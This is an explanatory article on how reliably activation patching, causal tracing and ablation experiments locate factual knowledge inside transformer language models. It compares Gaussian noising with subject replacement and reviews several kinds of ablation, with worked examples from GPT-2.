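# How reliable are patching and ablation experiments that locate facts in language models?

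## How researchers trace a fact inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. After enough training, it will continue "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well, and the association between the tower and the city ends up somewhere in those weights. To find out where, researchers damage or restore part of the network's internal activity and measure how the probability of the right answer changes. They use the results to support localization claims, which are claims that a fact or behaviour depends on particular components of the model.

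Causal tracing is the best known of these experiments. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) and ran it mainly on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 XL is now dated, but the experiment is still in use. Barez, Wu and colleagues treat it as a classical technique in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied causal tracing to models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right, and *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) applied it to models that take in sound as well as text.

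### Facts, tokens and layers

The experiments need a narrow definition of a fact. Meng and colleagues write each fact as a triple (s, r, o) of a subject, a relation and an object. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) give the example (Paris, is located in, France). A prompt states the subject and the relation and leaves the model to supply the object. The experimenter has to pick one of many possible prompts for each triple, since "is situated in" expresses the same relation as "is located in". The experimenter then measures the probability that the model assigns to the object as the next item of text. Triples cover a good deal of encyclopedic knowledge, but Meng and colleagues did not test logical, spatial or numerical knowledge.

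The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the Space Needle example that Hase and colleagues use, "Needle" becomes "Need" and "le". The last token in the subject's name, here "le", is called the last subject token. The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers called an embedding. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL, and each layer changes the vector at every token position.

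Most current language models are transformers, and each transformer layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between token positions. For example, the vector at "of" can take in information from "le" or "city", but in GPT-style models it can't take in information from later tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part is a feed-forward network that processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector at that position by a weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

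Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, so that at token position *i* and layer *l*

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where *h* is the vector after the layer (the hidden state), *a* is the attention output and *m* is the MLP output. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. If one writes the sum out from the bottom, as Barez and colleagues do, the hidden state at any layer equals the token's embedding plus everything that the attention and MLP parts have added at that position so far. A hidden state halfway up the stack therefore already contains the work of all the layers beneath it, and an experiment that finds this state important has not yet found the layer that made it so. Model builders have since changed many details (Llama 3 has gated MLP layers, and DeepSeek-V3 has sets of alternative MLP "experts"), but the additive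 scheme is the same.

### Three runs and two formulas

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching, in which researchers copy an internal activation from one run of a model into another and measure how the output changes. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, list several other names for activation patching, including interchange intervention and representation denoising, and some authors use "causal tracing" for the whole family of experiments. In Meng and colleagues' version, the experimenter adds noise to the subject and then restores clean activations piece by piece.

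The procedure takes three runs. In the clean run, the model processes the intact prompt while the experimenter saves all its internal activations. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", Hase and colleagues report that the model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.

In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject tokens, in this case "The", "Space", "Need" and "le", before the first layer operates on them. The words "is in the city of" stay as they were. The model can still register that the sentence calls for a city, but it has lost most of the information about which landmark the sentence concerns, and the probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001. (Gaussian noising, as researchers call this, is only one way to spoil a prompt. Another is to swap the subject for a similar one.)

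The restored run starts from the same noisy embeddings, but at one token and layer the experimenter replaces the damaged activation with the one saved from the clean run. The remaining layers then compute as usual. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, the restored activation carried information that the prediction depends on. The experimenter repeats this for every token and layer and plots the results as a grid. The Space Needle prompt has nine tokens, so the grid for a 48-layer model would have 432 cells. The layer with the largest effect is the tracing peak.

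Two differences summarise the runs. The total effect is the damage that the noise does:

$$\text{TE} = P_{\text{clean}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

The indirect effect of a particular state is the part of the probability that comes back when the experimenter restores that state:

$$\text{IE}_{i,l} = P_{\text{restored at } i,\,l}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

For the Space Needle, the total effect is 0.923 − 0.001 = 0.922. As a made-up example, suppose restoring some activations at "le" raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.462. The indirect effect would be 0.462 − 0.001 = 0.461, half of the total effect. Hase and colleagues divide the indirect effect by the total effect to get a fractional effect, which is 0 if the restoration did nothing and 1 if it brought back the original probability. This lets them compare prompts that the model completes with near certainty to prompts on which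 it is less certain.

The vocabulary comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that measures how much of a cause's effect travels through a given intermediate variable. Jesse Vig and colleagues had already used it in 2020 to study gender bias in language models. Neighbouring cells in the grid largely measure the same recovered information, because restoring a state at layer 15 also repairs much of what the later layers compute from it, so the cells are not shares that sum to the total.

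### What the first traces found

Meng and colleagues drew their prompts from CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records that they built for the same paper. They had GPT-2 XL generate text from the dataset's facts and templates, kept the cases in which the correct object appeared before any other capitalized word, and cut the text off just before the object. They then sampled 1,000 of these prompts at random. The model therefore completes every sampled prompt correctly, though not always confidently. The correct object's average probability in the clean run was 27.0%, compared with 92.3% in the Space Needle example. The researchers set the noise at three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings and drew it afresh ten times for each prompt, which lowered the average probability to 8.47%. They report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

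Two regions of the grid stood out. One was the last token of the prompt in the final layers, as expected, because the model computes its prediction from that token's final hidden state. The other was the last subject token in the middle layers. Restoring a single hidden state there, at layer 15 (the paper counts layers from 0), recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the total effect, even though that token may come several words before the answer.

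A hidden state is a running sum of what the MLP and attention layers add, so Meng and colleagues next tested the two separately. Because restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer had almost no effect, they restored ten adjacent layers at once, a procedure known as window patching. They plotted the combined effect at the window's middle layer. When they restored MLP outputs at the last subject token, the average effect peaked at 6.6 points, in the window centred on layer 17. Restoring attention outputs at the same token had an average effect of at most 1.6 points. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where its effect was largest around layer 32.

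Later work usually cites this peak in the middle MLP layers at the last subject token. The peak is less precise than a single layer number suggests, because a window centred on layer 17 runs from layer 13 to layer 22, about a fifth of the network. The averages also hide differences between facts. When the researchers took the best MLP window for each prompt separately, the restored probability averaged 23.6%, not far below the clean 27.0%. At the best fixed place for all prompts, it averaged 15.0%. Some of that gap must come from picking the maximum out of hundreds of values, but some is real variation. For the fact that Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters in Tokyo, for instance, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", and the last subject token, "Electric", contributed little.

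A further experiment gives better evidence of the MLP layers' role than the averages do. Meng and colleagues again restored a clean hidden state at the last subject token, but held the MLP outputs at that token fixed at their values from the corrupted run. The clean state could then influence the prediction through attention and the residual stream, but not by changing what the MLP layers at that token added. States in the lowest layers lost their causal effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. The researchers saw no such transition when they fixed the attention outputs instead.

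The natural reading is that an early clean state identifies the subject but does not yet carry the attribute that the prompt asks for, so it helps only if the middle MLP layers can process it. A later state already contains their output. This is evidence that the middle layers do more than pass along a signal from another component. But the experiment is not an independent check on the location, because it uses the same kind of noise and the same measure of success as the original traces.

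From these results, Meng and colleagues hypothesized that middle MLP layers in GPT-2 XL take in a vector that encodes the subject and add the subject's memorized properties to the residual stream over several layers. In their account, attention in higher layers then copies the accumulated information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store a given fact equally well. If so, the exact layer of a tracing peak may carry little information, and only the broad region would be a finding about the model.

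The same paper reports similar traces for two larger models, GPT-J (6 billion weights) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), though attention in the first layers at the last subject token plays a more visible role in them. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tracing on 17 models, including newer ones, and found the early-MLP pattern in most of the GPT and LLaMA families. In models based on Qwen, the earliest attention layers also had large effects, sometimes larger than those of the MLP layers.

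### Locating a fact in order to edit it

If a fact depends on a particular place in the network, changing the weights there should change the fact. Meng and colleagues based an editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), on this reasoning. ROME changes one weight matrix, the second matrix of a single MLP layer. The researchers treat this matrix as a memory that receives a vector for the subject and returns a vector of its properties. They used the averaged traces to choose the layer. In GPT-2 XL they chose layer 18, which they describe as the centre of the causal effect in the MLP layers, and in GPT-J the default is layer 6. ROME uses the same layer for every fact, regardless of that fact's own trace. On 7,500 CounterFact records, the edits to GPT-2 XL made a false object more probable than the true one in nearly all of the edited prompts and in 96.4% of rephrased ones. Edits also generalized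 best in the middle layers at the last subject token, and Meng and colleagues took this agreement with the traces as confirmation that tracing had found where the model stores its facts.

It has since become standard practice to locate a fact first and then edit it. Barez and colleagues say that ROME and two later editing methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, use causal tracing. They do not consider localization a complete analysis on its own, because a transformer can represent and process the same information in many places at once, and a component with a strong effect may be only a small part of the mechanism.

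The location of a tracing peak can also depend on how the experiment is set up. Meng and colleagues had to decide how to damage the subject, which wording to use, how many layers to restore together and how to score the outcome, and some reasonable alternatives give different results. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the subject for a similar one instead of adding noise, the clear peak around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL was no longer prominent. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a paper on a tool for exploring such traces, used noise and found the peak for the Space Needle fact at layer 18 with the wording "The Space Needle is located in downtown" and at layer 14 with "You can find the Space Needle in downtown". Before researchers interpret a peak as evidence about a model's memory, they therefore need to know whether another reasonable experiment would have found it in the same place.

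## What patching and ablation can and cannot show about location

Even if every reasonable experiment found the tracing peak in the same place, researchers could still disagree about what it shows. "The fact is stored here" can mean three things, each of which needs its own evidence: that the fact can be read from the activations at a site, that intervening on the site changes the answer, or that changing the weights there changes the fact.

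To test whether a fact can be read from a model's activations, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the fact from them. They can also use the logit lens, which converts an intermediate hidden state into word probabilities as if it were the final one. Patching and ablation test whether an intervention changes the answer. Editing methods such as ROME test what happens when the weights change.

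A probe can succeed on information that the model never uses. Conversely, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found that function vectors could change the model's behaviour even where the logit lens did not reveal the answer. Researchers extract these vectors from examples of a task and add them to a new run to make the model perform that task.

An intervention can also succeed when the weights don't hold the fact. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) stated a fact in the prompt, asked a question about it, and patched one position at a time to measure how much of the switch between the true answer and a false one each patch reproduced. Patching the position where the prompt stated the attribute reproduced the whole switch, up to the late layers. Patching the subject's name in the question reproduced none of it at any layer in either model tested. The patches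 located a fact that the model was reading from the prompt, so they could not have shown which weights to edit. Even for facts that a model recalls from its weights, Hase and colleagues found that tracing effects hardly predict which layer is best to edit.

Descriptions of the method sometimes fail to separate these claims. *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching* (2026) describes activation patching as a way to find where knowledge lies in a model's parameters, but the procedure copies activations and does not change the parameters.

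### Restoring an activation and corrupting one

Causal tracing restores clean activations in a corrupted run. One can also do the reverse: copy a corrupted activation into a clean run and check whether the right answer disappears. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call restoring a clean activation "denoising" and inserting a corrupted one "noising". (The names have little to do with Gaussian noise. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject, yet it is a denoising experiment.)

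An activation is sufficient for the answer if restoring it brings the answer back in an otherwise corrupted run. It is necessary if corrupting it destroys the answer in an otherwise clean run. Effects are usually partial, so researchers report how much of the answer returns or disappears.

Patching results depend on which two prompts are compared. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a prompt about the country Angela Merkel leads and another about the country Joe Biden leads. Patching between them can find components that distinguish the two politicians. It can't find a component that represents only that the answer is a country, because that component does the same thing in both runs.

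They explain the difference between the two directions with a made-up circuit. Components A and B feed into a component C, and only C affects the output. Suppose that A and B each have the value 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and let *f*(A, B) be 1 if the model gives the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. The effects of patching A are then

$$\text{restoring A: } f(1,0)-f(0,0) \qquad\qquad \text{corrupting A: } f(1,1)-f(0,1)$$

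Both formulas compare A = 1 with A = 0, but B is corrupted when the experimenter restores A and clean when the experimenter corrupts A.

If either component suffices (C = A OR B), restoring A alone brings the answer back (1 − 0 = 1), but corrupting A alone has no effect because B still supplies the answer (1 − 1 = 0). If the circuit needs both components (C = A AND B), restoring A has no effect while B is still corrupted (0 − 0 = 0), but corrupting A is enough to lose the answer (1 − 0 = 1). Patching B gives the same results as patching A.

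| How A and B combine | Restore A | Restore both | Corrupt A | Corrupt both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either suffices (OR) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The answer needs both (AND) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each supplies half of the answer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds the case in the last row to the other two. It is the only case where the two directions agree, because A's contribution doesn't depend on the state of B.

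Causal tracing works by restoring activations, so a large effect shows that a site can supply the answer, though the model might still answer correctly without it. A missing effect is harder to interpret. In an AND circuit, the answer requires two components together, so restoring either one alone has no effect even though each carries necessary information. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining such methods to non-experts, describes copying activations from "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in". It concludes that if the output doesn't change, the model encoded the relevant information elsewhere, which would be wrong for an AND circuit. Zhang and Nanda tested only restoring when they compared patching methods, and left the comparison with corrupting to future work.

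Patching results also depend on the order of the layers. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". If the experimenter corrupts components one at a time, the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words are all necessary. If the experimenter restores them one at a time, only the neuron has an effect. Its saved activation comes from a run in which the head had already copied "Nobel", so restoring the neuron also restores the effect of that copying.

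Chen and colleagues looked for the same patterns in GPT-2 small, using a standard test called indirect object identification (IOI). In this test, the model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The researchers labelled a connection between two components "AND" if they found it only by corrupting, "OR" if they found it only by restoring, and "additive" if they found it both ways.

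They then removed either one or two connections into the same component. With AND connections, removing one did about as much damage as removing two. With OR connections, removing one did little. With additive connections, removing two did much more damage than removing one. Some of this follows from how the connections were labelled, because a connection that corrupting had missed was bound to look harmless on its own. But the labels didn't guarantee that removing a second AND connection would add almost nothing. The OR connections also came almost entirely from components with the same function, as one would expect of backups. Facts may well have backups too, since *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) claims that models retrieve them redundantly.

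### What an ablation puts in a component's place

An ablation removes a component's contribution from an otherwise clean run, but later layers still need an input, so the experimenter must substitute some value for the missing output. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that the substitute can disrupt the model in two ways. It deletes information about the prompt, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure, but it can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. The rest of the model may then process the prompt as if it were a different one, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

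| Ablation | What it substitutes | Question it answers | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | What happens if the component adds nothing? | Zero may be far from any normal output |
| Mean | The component's average output over a set of prompts | How much do the differences between these prompts matter? | The average may be a value that never occurs, and it keeps whatever the prompts share |
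| Resampled | The output from another prompt | What happens if the component carries information about a different prompt? | The substitute can push the model towards a particular wrong answer |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage on the task | How well could the model do without prompt-specific information from this component? | The constant can supply anything that the prompts have in common |

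Suppose a component outputs 9 for prompts about Seattle and 11 for prompts about Paris. The information about the city is in the difference of 2. Zero ablation shifts the output by 9 or 11, so most of the change has nothing to do with the city. Mean ablation sets the output to 10, which removes the distinction but gives later layers a value they have never received. If the experimenter resamples from an equal mix of these prompts, the component still has the right city's value half the time.

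Optimal ablation is Li and Janson's own proposal. They measure the damage by comparing the ablated model's predictions with those of the intact model. If *g*(*a*) is the average loss on the task when the component always outputs the constant *a*, the method uses

$$a^* = \arg\min_a g(a)$$

which the researchers find by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean. Zero and mean ablation also insert constants, so they can't do less damage than *a*\*. Resampling inserts a different value each time, independently of the prompt. Its expected loss is therefore an average of *g*(*a*) over those values, and an average can't be below the minimum. None of these substitutes carries information about the particular prompt, so Li and Janson attribute any damage beyond the minimum to spoofing.

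By that standard, spoofing accounted for most of the loss that the older methods measured. Li and Janson tested single attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of the loss under resampling and 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation. But optimal ablation can understate a component's importance. If every prompt in the test set had the answer "Seattle", the best constant could supply "Seattle", and the component that normally supplies it would look unimportant.

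Li and Janson also used a trained constant for causal tracing in GPT-2 XL, replacing the subject's embeddings with it instead of adding Gaussian noise. Restoring the attention outputs of layers 30 to 34 at the last token of the prompt then recovered 42.6% of the lost probability. With Gaussian noise, the highest recovery for any window of five attention layers at that token was 20.2%. Meng and colleagues had found their attention peak in the same region, so the change of method roughly doubled the size of the effect but left its location much the same.

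Some of the increase comes from the method itself, because the researchers trained the constant to make restoration as successful as possible. That training can't explain why the average effect of windows centred on layers 15 to 23 fell from 7.0% to 1.7%. The new traces also showed effects above 8% for single attention layers (30, 32 and 34), whereas Meng and colleagues needed windows of several layers to see a clear effect.

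Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, examined how much such choices affect published findings about circuits. A circuit is a set of components and connections that researchers believe performs a task. To test one, they usually ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the model's performance remains. The researchers who described the IOI circuit in GPT-2 used mean ablation and found that the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. Miller and colleagues repeated the test using mean or resampled values, ablating whole components or single connections, either at all token positions or only at those the circuit's description left out. Some combinations gave scores above 100%. Others gave scores below 0%, which means that the ablated model preferred the wrong name.

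The averages also hid wide variation between prompts. Even with a single method, scores for the middle half of the prompts could span up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent.

One of their tests used a circuit from Pythia 2.8B, an open model from 2023, for recalling whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they mean-ablated the whole model, it got about 33% of the answers right, as expected from guessing among three sports. When they instead resampled activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it got none right. In both cases the model had lost the information about the original athlete, but the resampled activations had also supplied a wrong answer.

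Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly determines what task the circuit has to perform. They demonstrate this on a tiny transformer whose weights other researchers had compiled from a known program. At each position, the program computes the proportion of characters so far that are x's. One connection in this model carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit, but resampling replaces it with identical information, so the connection does not count. Which result is right depends on whether working out the positions is part of the task, and no further measurement could settle that. Similarly, in experiments on facts, mean ablation over many prompts that ask for a city may leave the signal "the answer is a city" in place, while zero ablation will remove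 it.

Whatever the substitute, ablating one component at a time overlooks components that have a backup, as corrupting does in the toy model. Later components may also partly compensate for the loss. Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *SCIURus* that larger models are often insensitive to the loss of a single layer. They studied factual recall in eight models, including Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models with two to thirteen billion weights. Besides ablating single layers, they set the outputs of random subsets of components to zero and used linear regression to estimate each component's effect.

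If each component in the toy model were ablated half of the time, such a regression would give A an effect of 0.5 in both the OR circuit and the AND circuit. It would find both components in either circuit, but it wouldn't show how they combine.

### Carrying a fact and storing it

Suppose that both directions of patching and every kind of ablation agreed that a particular MLP layer matters for a fact. The association between the subject and the answer could still be in the weights of an earlier layer. Leaving out biases and normalization, the output of a simple MLP layer is

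$$m = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,h)$$

where *h* is the hidden state that the layer receives, the two *W*s are its weight matrices and σ is the nonlinear function between them. The clean output depends on the weights and on the clean input, and restoring *m* brings back the joint result. If an early layer has already written "Seattle" into *h* and layer 17 only amplifies it, restoring the output of layer 17 may well bring "Seattle" back. Layer 17 then carries the fact, but the weights that link the tower to the city are further down. Restoring a whole hidden state, which is a running sum over layers, is more ambiguous still.

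Meng and colleagues' experiment with fixed MLP outputs partly answers this objection. It showed that clean states in the lowest layers have an effect only if the MLP layers above can process them. But that would also be true if the MLP layers amplified or reformatted a signal that those states already contained.

Experiments that move weights between models give more direct evidence about storage. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired base Llama models with versions trained further to follow instructions. They gave both models in a pair the same prompt and copied the weights of single attention heads or MLP neurons from the trained version into the base model. They measured how much of an internal signal for the instruction appeared. For comparison, they copied activations between the two models.

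When Llama-3.2-3B was instructed to write in capital letters, copying activations identified mostly attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights tended to identify neurons in early layers. The two methods found few of the same components. Ablating a few of the heads badly damaged performance, but restoring only those heads recovered little of it, so they were necessary but not sufficient.

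Sun and colleagues then traced which neurons supply the 20 most important heads. Across six instructions, these neurons overlapped by an average of 35% with those that weight patching had picked out. This fits the idea that early neurons produce the signal and middle-layer heads collect it. However, the study tested instructions rather than facts, and its method can find only weights that differ between the two versions of a model. For attention heads, they also copied only two of the four weight matrices, which may make the heads look less important as a source of the signal.

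In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) applied a related method to facts. They argue that activation patching overwrites what earlier layers have computed, so it can't distinguish a component that extracts a fact from one that passes it along. They trained four models (GPT-2 XL, Pythia 2.8B, Llama 3 and Gemma 1.1) on invented facts about which actors had appeared together in films. They then ran each model with its original weights, swapping in the newly trained ones at chosen token positions.

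With the new weights at only two positions, the first actor's name and the last token of the prompt, a model completed the facts almost as well as it did with the new weights at every position. With the new weights everywhere except these two positions, its accuracy was close to zero. In some cases the new weights at one of the positions were enough, as in the OR circuit, and in others they were needed at both.

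The actor's name corresponds to the subject tokens where Meng and colleagues found their peak. Nief and colleagues could also supply most of the missing facts by changing weights at the last token alone, in the attention output matrices and MLP layers of the last quarter of the network. They did this in Gemma and Llama 3 models that had already learned the form of the task. This route was much weaker in GPT-2 XL and Pythia, so traces of GPT-2 XL may be a poor guide to where newer models retrieve facts. The models learned all of these facts in brief additional training, mostly on artificial articles, and they may retrieve facts from their original training differently. Both routes were weaker when the researchers trained Gemma on Wikipedia articles about real films.

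## How the choice of corruption changes the result

Every patching experiment needs a corrupted run, and the way the experimenter corrupts the prompt determines what information patching can restore. If the experimenter hides the words "Space Needle" with random noise, patching shows which activations help the model when it has almost no usable subject. If the experimenter replaces the Space Needle with another landmark, patching shows which activations make the model name one city rather than another. In GPT-2 XL, these two experiments give quite different results for the middle MLP layers.

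### How Gaussian noising works

Gaussian noising damages the prompt only once, before the first layer. By then the embeddings also contain information about each token's position, and the experimenter adds a random vector to those of the subject:

$$h_i^{(0)} \leftarrow h_i^{(0)} + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,(3\sigma)^2 I)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings, and the *I* means that the noise is drawn independently for each number in the vector. The noise also changes the hidden states of the words after the subject, because attention brings in information from the noisy positions. A single noise sample may do unusually little or great damage, so Meng and colleagues averaged each prompt's results over ten samples.

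The choice of three standard deviations does not come from theory. The noise has to lower the probability of the right answer enough for the effects of restoration to be measurable. When Meng and colleagues tried one standard deviation, the average total effect was so small that they could hardly make out the effects of restoring anything. For two larger models, they set the noise level directly, at 0.025 for GPT-J and 0.03 for GPT-NeoX, to match the size of those models' embeddings.

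Later papers still use this convention, but they measure σ differently. Meng and colleagues measured it on tokens sampled from text, where common tokens appear more often. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026), which traces facts in models that send each token to a few of many MLP "experts", measures it on the embedding matrix, which contains each vocabulary entry once. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* uses the embeddings of subject tokens. Three standard deviations can therefore be a different amount of noise in each paper, even for the same model.

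### Too little noise and too much

Suppose a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.90 and weak noise lowers it to 0.86. The total effect is 0.04, and an activation that restores half the drop has an effect of 0.02. If the probability in the corrupted run varies by about 0.03 from draw to draw, an average over ten draws is uncertain by about 0.01, which is half the activation's effect. With stronger noise, the probability might fall to 0.02. An activation that restores half the drop then has an effect of 0.44, which is easy to see.

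Results divided by the total effect are still unreliable when the corruption is weak, because dividing by a number close to zero magnifies small errors. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a study of how language models evaluate sources, had this problem with a 64-layer model. The researchers added the usual noise to the text that presents an analyst, then restored activations one layer at a time. In some conditions the noise had almost no effect, so they capped the most extreme 5% of values at each end.

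Strong noise has a different cost. If the numbers in an embedding have a spread of σ and the noise has a spread of *k*σ, the variances add, and the noisy vector has a spread of

$$\sigma\sqrt{1+k^2}$$

Its correlation with the original embedding is one divided by the same square root. These values follow, leaving aside the position information:

| Noise added to each number | Typical distance from the average embedding (ordinary token = 1) | Correlation with the original embedding |
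|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Gaussian, 1σ | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Uniform between −3σ and 3σ | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Gaussian, 3σ | 3.16 | 0.32 |
| Gaussian, 10σ | 10.05 | 0.10 |

At the usual noise setting, the noisy vector is more than three times as far from the average embedding as an ordinary token, and only a tenth of its variance comes from the word. The model never received such vectors in training. Transformer layers rescale their input before processing it, so the excess length probably matters less than the direction, but the direction doesn't correspond to any word.

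To check whether their traces depended on the form of the noise, Meng and colleagues also tried uniform noise between −3σ and 3σ. Its effects were large enough for tracing but smaller than those of Gaussian noise. This is consistent with the table, since uniform noise over this range has a standard deviation of only 1.73σ.

They also drew noise with the same mean and covariance as real token embeddings, so that it varied most in the directions in which embeddings vary most. This noise again produced smaller effects than the standard noise, but they were large enough to trace. Apart from the shift in the mean, it should be about as large overall as the one-standard-deviation noise that had proved too weak, so the direction of the noise seems to matter as well as its size.

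In another variant, Meng and colleagues also added noise to the token after the subject. The effects still concentrated at the last subject token, though they were somewhat weaker. This is good evidence that the token doesn't stand out only because it is the last one damaged. From all these variants, they concluded that causal tracing is robust to the noise configuration. But every variant still replaced a recognisable subject with random vectors, so none could show what happens when the corrupted prompt is an ordinary sentence.

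### Replacing the subject with another one

Token replacement uses a second real prompt as the corrupted one. For example, the clean prompt might be about the Eiffel Tower and the corrupted prompt about the Colosseum, a pair that Zhang and Nanda also use. The experimenter restores activations from the clean prompt and measures how far they move the answer from "Rome" to "Paris". The two subjects need the same number of tokens, so that every activation has a counterpart at the same position. They also need different answers, because otherwise there would be nothing to restore.

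Zhang and Nanda compared noise and replacement on 145 pairs of factual prompts, which they assembled from the datasets of Meng and colleagues. They used each prompt once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one. GPT-2 XL gave the right answer an average probability of 49.0% on these prompts, compared with 27.0% on the original sample. After corrupting the prompts with each method, Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs at the last subject token, five adjacent layers at a time.

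With noise, they found a clear peak near layer 16, as Meng and colleagues had. With replacement, the peak was much weaker and did not stand out. This was true whether they measured the probability of the right answer or the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right answer minus its score for the other subject's answer. They repeated the comparison with other window sizes, and the peak under noise was two to five times as high as under replacement. (The first three layers had large effects too, but Zhang and Nanda set these aside because the first MLP layer of GPT-2 strongly affects the output on any task.)

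The scale of measurement may explain part of the gap. On these prompts, GPT-2 XL's average logit difference in favour of the right answer was 6.85. Each prompt is also its partner's corrupted version, so replacement changes the average to −6.85, and a full restoration has to raise it by 13.7. If noise merely erased the preference, a full restoration would have to raise it by only 6.85. A group of layers that added 2 to the logit difference in both runs would then score 15% under replacement and 29% under noise. This could account for a factor of about two, but not five. It also can't explain why the peak stopped standing out, because dividing by a larger total shrinks every layer's effect by the same proportion.

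The two corrupted runs also differ in what information remains outside the restored activations. After noising, the restored layers supply the only coherent information about the subject, whereas after replacement, the remaining layers and subject tokens still carry information about the Colosseum. The restored layers may fail to outweigh that information even if they carry the fact about the Eiffel Tower, so a flat trace under replacement does not prove that the middle layers are unimportant.

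A third form of corruption, replacing the subject's embeddings with a trained constant, also makes the last subject token look less important. Li and Janson compared it with noise by restoring MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL, five layers at a time, either at all subject tokens or only at the last one. With noise, restoring the last token recovered 19.3% of the lost probability and restoring all of them recovered 33.8%, so the last token alone produced more than half of the joint effect. With the constant, the figures were 11.1% and 35.2%, so the last token produced less than a third.

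Li and Janson take this as some evidence that the earlier subject tokens matter more than Meng and colleagues thought. The comparison is imperfect because the trained constant depends on which activations the experimenter restores, so the two results may come from different corrupted runs.

### Evidence that noise disrupts the model's mechanisms

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise, besides removing information, may stop parts of the model from working as they do on ordinary text. If so, restoring a clean activation would not have its normal effect. They looked for evidence in the indirect object identification task because earlier research had described many of the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses for it.

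In the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the second "John" makes "Mary" the right answer. Three attention heads, the name movers, copy a name from earlier in the sentence to the output. Heads in earlier layers make them less likely to copy the name that occurs twice. Zhang and Nanda either added noise to the second "John" or replaced it with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer.

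Each head's attention weights over the tokens it can attend to sum to 1. On 500 clean prompts, the name mover heads put an average weight of 0.58 on the correct name. Replacement kept this pattern but swapped the two names. With noise, the weight on the originally correct name fell to 0.26, and the other name received 0.21.

This result suggests that something broke, but doesn't prove it. If noise hides which name occurs twice, an intact mechanism would split its attention between the names in much the same way. Zhang and Nanda got stronger evidence by restoring the clean activations of the upstream heads. On a scale where 1 is the clean value, this returned the logit difference to 1.04 under replacement but only to 0.49 under noise. The restored activations were the same in both cases and carried the information about which name to avoid, so something else in the noisy run must have interfered.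 Zhang and Nanda guess that further corrupted information reaches the name movers by other paths.

Under noise, patching suggested that one helpful head harms performance, an effect that Zhang and Nanda never saw under replacement. In the clean run, this first-layer head attends from the second "John" to the first and signals that the name is a duplicate, which helps the model answer. In the noisy run, the head received the noisy embedding directly, and its usual attention pattern largely disappeared.

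Noise and replacement also disagree on other tasks. GPT-2 small can complete "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a number above 45. For this task, the two methods picked out mostly different attention heads. Replacement found largely the same heads that other researchers had found with more elaborate methods, while Zhang and Nanda described the results under noise as extremely noisy. When a four-layer model completed Python documentation, the two methods disagreed about many heads but usually agreed on the two most important ones.

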